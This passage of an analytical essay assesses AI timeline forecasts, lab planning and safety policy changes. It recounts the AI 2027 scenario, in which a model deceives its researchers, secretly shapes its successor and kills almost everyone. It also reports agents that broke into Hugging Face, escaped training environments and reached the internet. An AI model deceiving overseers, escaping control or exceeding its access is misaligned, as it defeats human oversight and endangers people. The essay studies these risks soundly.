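Dubach points out a more basic weakness in the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Governments could control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. But anyone who steals a trained model can copy it indefinitely, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how far methods can spread through published papers and reverse engineering. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce and hard to make, so Amodei's plan to restrict them has a firmer basis than one that depends on keeping algorithms secret.

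Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund suggests that he believes his forecast, but it also gives him a financial reason to want investors to believe it.

### The decision in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, the OpenBrain story by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, centers on the danger that Amodei puts first, a model with harmful aims. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that makes about as much progress in algorithms each week as would ordinarily take a year. Researchers find evidence that it is working against them, but no proof. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, two months of work equals almost nine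 years of ordinary progress, so even a short pause would seem to give up a lot of progress.

In one ending, the committee carries on after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, governments come to depend on it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside experts, who catch it lying. OpenBrain then builds safer models whose reasoning people can read, and the government gives it control of its American competitors' computing power to protect its lead. OpenBrain eventually develops a superintelligence that follows instructions, and the United States reaches an agreement with China.

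The AI is equally capable in both endings, which differ because a few people respond differently to ambiguous evidence. Their vote matters only if the safety problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Racing ahead would also have turned out well if quick fixes were enough, and a few months of caution would not have prevented disaster if making Agent-4's successor safe took five years. The hopeful ending therefore depends on researchers solving in months a problem that nobody has yet solved, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't present it as a recommended plan.

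Both endings also depend on superintelligent AI being able to transform industry and the military within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to change the economy, would reject that assumption even if Agent-4 arrived on schedule. Slower change would give people more time to notice a dangerous model and switch it off, but it would help less against a model that hid its aims until people depended on it.

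### Racing, cooperating and sharing

At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Altman said he wanted many people and countries to have access to advanced AI, and warned that concentrating it in one company or country could lead to ruin. He suggested that the world might need an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. At the same summit, Hassabis said he expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Taken literally, that is a rate of change a hundred times that of the Industrial Revolution, compared with the tenfold increase Amodei forecast for biology.

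Altman's hope for wide access to advanced AI conflicts with Amodei's fear of what individuals could do with it. OpenAI itself put new security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026. Ordinary uses can be widely available while dangerous ones are limited, but whoever sets the limits gains some of the power that Altman wants to spread.

Hassabis can cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and its developers could check its predictions against known structures. For many diseases, researchers have neither comparable data nor known answers to check predictions against, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence of how soon AI could cure them.

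All these forecasters expect AI to change the world much faster than earlier technologies did, and see a danger that a few people will control it. They disagree about China. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, then offer a share of the benefits to other countries that support it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race and prevent hostile states from building superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the race makes the dangerous choice tempting. Altman's international body would presumably need China's cooperation to work.

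Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that a country with a lead in AI could use part of that lead to work on safety. In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue developing it. But he thought chip controls could give democracies time to be more careful. By September he was calling for the industry to limit its pace.

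An American company can use that time only if its American competitors slow down too. Suppose the leading company is twelve months ahead of China but two months ahead of the next American company. If it pauses alone for three months, it loses first place to that American competitor, though the United States keeps most of its lead over China. Aschenbrenner would solve this by merging the laboratories, and Amodei by putting them all under the same legal rules.

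A merger would end the domestic race but leave one organisation with most of the power and no domestic competitor to expose its mistakes. Several companies could check one another's work, but Amodei warns that their models might all fail in the same way because the companies train them in similar ways. Rules that bind every company would keep more of them in business than a merger would, but the rules would have to be strict enough that no company could gain much by breaking them.

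## How accurate and how independent the forecasts have been

By late 2026, enough forecasts from 2025 had come due for a first check of the laboratories' record. Insiders mostly predicted the right abilities but expected them too soon, while outside experts underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, we need a question with a clear answer, a deadline and a probability. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often use the Brier score:

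(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He gave no probability, but in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests reading him as about 65% confident that it would happen within six months. If it didn't happen, Amodei scores 0.65², or 0.42, while a sceptic who said 30% scores 0.09. If it did, Amodei scores 0.12 and the sceptic 0.49.

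One question can't show who is the better forecaster, since people who are 65% confident should be wrong about a third of the time. Over many questions, though, forecasters can expect to score better by stating their real confidence. Someone who is 65% confident can expect an average score of 0.23 if they say so, and a worse score of 0.35 if they claim to be certain. Hardly anyone keeps such a score for chief executives, so they lose little by sounding surer than they are.

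### AI writing 90% of the code

Amodei made this forecast on March 10, 2025, in answer to an interviewer's question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that a year on, AI "may" be writing practically all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) reported the first claim as "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed "may" in the second to "will".

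For the industry as a whole, the forecast was wrong. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be about four times Claude's estimate for the forecast to have been right.

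Greenblatt instead tested the interpretation most favourable to Amodei, that he meant Anthropic's own code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) includes a company-wide figure from Anthropic, which published a more precise one in June.

| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei, quoted by Redwood Research |
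| October 2025 | 7 | about 50% of merged code | Greenblatt's estimate |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70% to 90% | Nolan |
| May 2026 | 14 | over 80% of merged code | Anthropic |

Amodei's range for September doesn't show whether the forecast came true, because 70% would fall short of it and 90% would meet it. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Greenblatt believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and he complains that Amodei never clearly corrected the record.

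Greenblatt guessed that the real wait would be nine to fifteen months. This looks about right, since Claude's share was over 80% after fourteen months and Anthropic's count missed some of Claude's work. The middle of Amodei's range was four and a half months, so he was right about where programming at Anthropic was going but expected it to get there two or three times too fast.

In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places". He also called the share of code "a very weak criterion", because writing 90% of the lines is far from doing 90% of an engineer's work. This is consistent with his caveat in 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do. But it means the forecast was never good evidence about jobs, even though he made it in an answer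 about them.

Amodei also said that evening that Anthropic's models might that year reach ASL-3, the company's label for models that could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Anthropic did raise its safety level to ASL-3 in 2025, but the company makes that decision itself. He also forecast, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence, that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two to four years. Few laboratory leaders give both a probability and a time frame. If no such AI exists by March 2029, his Brier score for that forecast will be about 0.56, taking his confidence as 75 percent.

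Anthropic's own forecast can be checked sooner. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* If "expect" meant 60%, a miss would give Anthropic a squared error of 0.36 and Greenblatt one of 0.004. A miss looks likely, since METR found in November that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. Amodei's more recent forecast extends to mid-2028.

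### OpenAI's research intern

When Sam Altman set OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern, he called it only "plausible" that the company would reach it by September 2026, according to TechRadar. On September 6, OpenAI said it had met the goal.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result itself. OpenAI's definition requires only well-defined work under human direction, which describes what many human interns do. But OpenAI gave this definition in the same post that announced success. A stricter test would have used a definition set in advance and measurements taken by someone else.

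OpenAI's figures suggest that whether it met its goal depends heavily on how "a research intern" is defined. In October its agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If over half of those successes needed human help, as they had earlier in the year, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks unaided. OpenAI met the goal by its own definition, but an outsider could reasonably conclude that the agents did not yet amount to a research intern.

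### AI 2027 after one year

Kokotajlo and his colleagues, some of them former lab insiders and others outsiders, graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
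|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Scores on the benchmark started at 72%, so they rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

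The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 would have been 0.75, and the median 0.84. The method they chose gave a less flattering result, which is some reassurance given that they were grading their own predictions.

They gave their lowest score, 17%, to AI's uplift to research, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explains in a comment at Second Thoughts. For example, if the story had uplift rising from 1.10 to 1.30, and they later decided that it had really risen from 1.00 to 1.13, it would have covered only 0.03 of the expected 0.20 when measured from the original starting point, although it had grown by 0.13. AI Futures Project says their estimate for early 2025 was too high because they wrote the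 story before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

A pace of 0.65 is slower than the story's but close to what the authors forecast. In the story, AI that can do all of a company's programming arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The authors' rough median when they published was 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the story differed from their forecast because they wanted to give specific details, even if these made the story less likely. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true.

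The qualitative predictions did better, and *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* rates most of them as on pace. The authors concede that some were easy, such as the prediction that companies would have written rules for their models' behaviour, which they already had when AI 2027 came out. Others are almost impossible to grade. A reader of the LessWrong version points out that people may later discover a model wasn't aligned, but they can't confirm that it is.

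The grade was also out of date within months. The story has the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May. The prediction that scored worst, that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, no longer looks far off. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI's added help made progress about 1.6 times as fast, though the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

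Kokotajlo had also written an earlier forecast, in 2021, covering the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he is hardly neutral, but he does list misses. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't come.

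### How quickly views change

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new coding agents to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin tells this story partly to show that the change caught him out too, because he had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer when opinion shifted.

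Karpathy had good reason to change his mind about coding agents, since Claude Opus 4.5 had come out between his two assessments. But the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no comparable jump. Agents had been improving steadily and became reliable enough to be worth using, which feels sudden to a programmer. A forecaster who relies on personal experience will therefore tend to be too pessimistic just before agents reach such a threshold and perhaps too optimistic just after.

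Published forecasts change for similar reasons. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 partly because of new data and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His impression of the model led him to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need (at 80% success) from three years to one. That reduction is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his assumed pace, so it accounts for roughly a third of the shift.

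### Why some reviews find too much optimism and others too little

Every year a LessWrong writer, jessicata, collects and grades predictions about AI. Most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. They included a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, and a claim that the agent Manus would soon replace half of all white-collar jobs. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of ten difficult tasks. In her own prediction, jessicata underestimated progress. She thought that models might solve a particular word puzzle but would probably still fail at similar ones that people find easy.

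The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found the opposite error. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the median forecast was still years too late.

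Experts also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch AI's corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

The two reviews can both be right because they cover different people and different questions. A collection of notable predictions over-represents bold ones, as jessicata acknowledges, and few of the people in it worked at frontier laboratories. The institute chose its panel in advance, put the same questions to everyone and reported the median, which leaves out the boldest answers.

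Many of the bold predictions were also about events in the world, while the panel's worst errors were about tests. Test scores can rise a long way before AI can run anything. Wiblin reports that on GDPval, a set of well-specified office tasks, graders preferred the best models' answers to humans' about 40% of the time in September 2025 and over 95% of the time by mid-2026, although AI did the later grading. Meanwhile, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired staff and obtained permits, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

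Forecasters don't always underestimate test scores and overestimate real-world effects. In a separate survey about 2025, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 81%. The same people expected only half the revenue that AI companies earned. Amodei also underestimated revenue in early 2026, when he guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth would slow a little. At the tenfold rate, Anthropic's revenue would have risen from $9–10 billion to about $25 billion by May, but the actual figure was nearly twice that.

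Insiders' forecasts about well-measured abilities have been more accurate. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about twelve hours at 50% success, but at 80% success even Claude Mythos Preview reached only about four hours. Greenblatt, who was right to doubt Amodei about code, expected time horizons to double every 170 days, but so far they have doubled faster.

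A forecast over many years can go wrong because of a single number. Ajeya Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well in her earlier model of AI timelines, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual rate for frontier AI was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the 30% rate and 243 times as efficient at the 200% rate.

### What outside forecasters expect

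The panel in Murphy and colleagues' paper has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. A separate group is made up of superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The average expert gives a 23% chance that by 2030 the world will look most like a "rapid" scenario, the one closest to what laboratory leaders predict, and a 28% chance that it will look most like a "slow" one with few improvements.

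In the spring of 2026 the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that assumption, experts give roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

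Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much earlier. In late July 2026 they forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the first "general AI system" for October 2032. The panel's definition is very demanding, because AI would not meet it if the best people still beat AI in a single occupation. That probably explains part of the gap between 2032 and 2050, but these groups of outsiders also seem to disagree about the pace of progress.

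The experts' poor record of predicting benchmark results is a reason to doubt their 2050 forecast, but it doesn't prove the laboratories right. AI could pass every test the panel considered and still be unable to do a job such as running a café.

### Who gains from an early date

As Fortune pointed out, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published *When AI builds itself*, and investors valued the company at almost $1 trillion in June 2026. A forecast that AI will soon do most research can lead investors to expect higher earnings from Claude, which would benefit the company and any staff who own shares. Laboratories also attract people who already expect rapid progress, which further biases their forecasts.

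Companies can also make their own forecasts come true. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn how to use it and to test it. This raises the share of code that Claude writes, even when a person could have done the job as quickly. OpenAI could similarly give researchers more computing power for agents as its deadline approached.

Current staff usually can't discuss unreleased models or contradict their chief executive in public. Greenblatt, an outsider, based his estimate of Anthropic's code partly on private conversations with employees, some of whom apparently knew the information but couldn't publish it themselves. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

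There is also good evidence that these forecasts are not just marketing. On the weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. Both measures would delay OpenAI's products. NDTV reported the same month that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned before his shares vested and was warning that AI could kill everyone. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of AI development.

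These people gave something up or risked doing so, which is good evidence that they believe what they say. It is weaker evidence that they are right about dates, because someone can resign over a danger that is real but twenty years away.

The companies also publish figures that make them look less advanced. In July METR (2026) estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI was making researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview put the gain for research and development as a whole "well short of" that. Greenblatt trusts precise claims in system cards more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because the company has more ways of catching mistakes in system cards. It seems sensible to apply the same rule to the laboratories' forecasts.

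### How independent the outsiders are

The forecasters outside the laboratories share a lot of evidence and read one another's drafts. AI Futures Project considers METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Cotra works at METR, and she and Kokotajlo both commented on Greenblatt's article about Anthropic's code. AI Futures Project also gives a little weight to laboratory researchers who say automated research is coming soon. If METR's measurements were misleading, many of these forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

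Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap matters. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2, so the other nine add very little. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but ten similar dates from people who all rely on METR's chart are much weaker evidence than ten dates reached separately.

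### Which way the biases push

Money, hiring and public targets push insiders to forecast earlier dates. So does their daily work in programming and AI research, because AI has improved fastest in those areas. People who want to warn the public also have a reason to choose an early date, since a late warning is useless.

Other biases push forecast dates later. Academics can lose respect by predicting dramatic change, and outsiders see new models after the laboratories do. Surveys can also anchor people on low numbers. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that Americans were using generative AI in 2% of working hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later estimate put the starting figure at 4.1%. The same ninefold growth from that figure would have given a forecast of 37%. Companies may also prefer low estimates when a high one would require them to add safeguards.

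We can use the record so far to roughly correct Amodei's June 2026 forecast that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for another year or two. Events took about 1.5 times as long as *AI 2027* predicted, and two to three times as long as Amodei expected for code. Multiplying that one to two years by 1.5 gives a range from the end of 2027 to mid-2029, and multiplying by three gives mid-2029 to mid-2032. Two cases are weak evidence for any correction, and powerful AI may run into obstacles that AI programming didn't. But even the later range ends almost two decades before the expert panel's median.

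## How laboratories plan around their own forecasts

On the corrected estimates, powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, could arrive between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2032. A laboratory has to decide now how many chips to order and when to start securing its data centres. To make these decisions, it needs to estimate the chance that powerful AI will arrive before it is ready, and the consequences of acting too early or too late.

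### Starting early enough

Suppose a company wants to make its models much harder to steal before any model can train its own successor, and that doing so takes 18 months. It might build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work and write its own versions of software it now gets from outside. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is doing both.

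Clark put the odds at 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. If the company starts at the beginning of 2027, it will finish at the beginning of July 2028. The chance that the event has already happened by then is the 30% for 2027 plus half of the 30% for 2028, or about 45%.

In general, if F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t, a measure that starts at time s and takes L to complete will be late with probability

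F(s + L)

With Clark's odds spread evenly over each year, work that starts in January 2027 has these chances:

| Time the work takes | Ready at the start of | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2027 | 7.5% |
| 6 months | July 2027 | 15% |
| 12 months | January 2028 | 30% |
| 18 months | July 2028 | 45% |
| 24 months | January 2029 | 60% |

Each month of delay adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk, whether the company starts late or the project overruns. To keep the risk at 10%, the company would have to finish the 18-month project by the end of April 2027, which means it should have started in October 2025. Clark published his odds in May 2026, so a company that acted on them immediately would still have started about six months late.

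A company may still have reason to delay some safeguards, because one designed too early may protect against the wrong thing. A filter built for chatbots, for example, would do little to contain agents that write and run code. Starting the 18-month project a year earlier, in January 2026, would have cut the chance of being late from 45% to 15%, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 30% of the harm the safeguard would prevent. A company could easily justify an early start on a safeguard against the theft of its best model, but not on one against a minor nuisance.

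The company can also delay the event by waiting to train its next model until the safeguard is ready, but it can't decide when its competitors train theirs.

### Buying computing power

Computing power also takes a long time to arrive, but here the worse mistake is to buy too much too early. In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Patel that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide that year how much computing power it would have in 2027. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued for two more years, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and ordering computing power to match would commit Anthropic to about $5 trillion over five years.

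Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing capacity and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Covering that bill would take two consecutive tenfold increases in yearly revenue, starting from $10 billion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, and if the second tenfold increase came a year late, it would be $100 billion. He therefore buys enough capacity to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepts the risk of having too little for his customers.

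Patel thought this was inconsistent with Amodei's timelines. Amodei had a hunch that powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two, and he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten years. Patel argued that if a company really expected a country of geniuses, it should buy as many chips as it could. If customers were slow to use the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or improve the AI.

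Amodei's own simplified figures show why a company can expect a boom and still not buy for it. In his example, $100 billion of computing power a year, half of it used for research, supports $150 billion of revenue. Let p be the chance that the boom comes on time. Another $100 billion of computing power pays for itself on average only if

p × 150 > 100

so p has to be more than two thirds. A chief executive who puts the chance at 60% can expect only $90 billion back from each extra $100 billion, and shouldn't spend it, even though he thinks the boom will probably come on time. At 80% he can expect $120 billion. But he also has a one-in-five chance of owing $100 billion with no customers to pay for it, and if that bankrupts the company, it won't be around when the boom does come.

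The company can use idle chips to train models, which lowers the probability it needs, though Amodei thinks not by much. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's computing power gives researchers 1.4 times as much, which would reduce a model's loss by less than 2% under the 2020 scaling law. When Patel asked about a competitor that bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing power, Amodei conceded that it would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first.

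Patel still thought Amodei was behaving like someone who expected such revenues in ten years. Amodei replied that the industry was building about as much as short timelines imply. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year, reaching around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. These figures are his extrapolation, and companies had not placed orders on that scale.

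A laboratory's chip orders are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about timing. A cautious order is compatible with short timelines, although someone who expected little before 2035 would be unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars. Profits can also mislead. According to Amodei, a laboratory makes a profit when it underestimates demand, and a loss when it overestimates demand and has chips left over for research. Anthropic seems to have underestimated demand in 2026, since by May its revenue was nearly twice what tenfold growth implied.

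The same uncertain forecast can justify building safeguards in time for an early arrival of advanced AI and buying chips for a later one. Finishing a safeguard a year too soon wastes some money, but buying $1 trillion of chips that early can bankrupt the company.

### Measuring ability instead of guessing dates

The laboratories have tried to plan for dangerous abilities without depending on dates. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, or stop until it has them. The company tests each new model against these thresholds and acts on the results, so the same rule applies whether an ability arrives in 2027 or 2031.

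The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven months later, it designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had started a safeguard that takes 18 months to build on the day it first reached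 High, the work would have been less than half finished when it designated Astra Critical.

A company with thresholds still needs a forecast, because it has to decide how far below the dangerous level to start preparing. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, the company tests for it every three months, and the safeguard takes a year to build. In the worst case, the ability passes the company's warning line just after a test. The safeguard is then ready 15 months later, and by that time the ability has grown by a factor of

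2^(15/4) ≈ 13

so the warning line has to be at a thirteenth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, a little under a quarter would be low enough. The dispute about how fast AI improves therefore comes back as a dispute about where to put the warning line.

OpenAI's latest proposal would make capability limits easier to plan for. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on November 30 or shortly after, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.8 gives 6.0. Scaling laws let a company predict the loss before training, so it could tell roughly which planned model would cross a limit. It can't predict hacking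 ability this way and has to test for it.

But perplexity, like the scaling laws, is of little use for predicting any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. In deciding whether to let a model past the first limit, it would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI has found that this monitoring gets harder as models improve.

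### Who can change the rules

Laboratories can change the thresholds they set for themselves. In August, as Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an admission that the old one was outdated. It may well have been, because few people in April 2025 were planning for agents that break out of their own training environments. But a company that rewrites a rule just as it begins to bind can also weaken it. Comparing what the two versions require for a model like Astra will show whether OpenAI has made its rules stricter.

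The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In the same week, OpenAI announced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that ordered its chips a year or two earlier without allowing for this overhead has to take the computing power from research or customers.

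Anthropic changed its rules more drastically when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic had promised in the policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that promise and was built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

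In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It said that slowing frontier AI development would require an agreement among several well-funded laboratories, with rules for starting, ending and overseeing the pause.

This argument is sound about competitors. If Anthropic is a month ahead and stops for six, the world gets a dangerous model only one month later than it otherwise would, from a company that may be less careful. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about the June proposal, calling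 it a pledge "that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse.

Anthropic's defenders can say that a promise the company would break under pressure is worse than none, because others might rely on it. But the old promise gave outsiders a fixed standard, and they would have noticed if Anthropic broke it, whereas risk reports are harder to fail. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the reports valuable and often embarrassing for the companies, but doubts that anyone could write requirements that an unwilling company couldn't get around. He adds that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually uses.

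In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his promise to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't name a result that would change his mind. Zvi asks for a better argument that Anthropic can build AI safely, and for an explanation of how Amodei would find out if it couldn't. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met, just as they can't tell whether a forecast with no date has failed.

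### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies held back some of their work in 2026, although neither stopped development altogether.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical |
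| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Probably break-ins by its models during evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model that reached the internet |
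| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | The model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher safety standard, with no incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August pause to the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and to early evidence about Astra. The second cause is close to a forecast, because OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI doesn't say whether either cause alone would have been enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that while the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller models to gather evidence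 that its safeguards worked.

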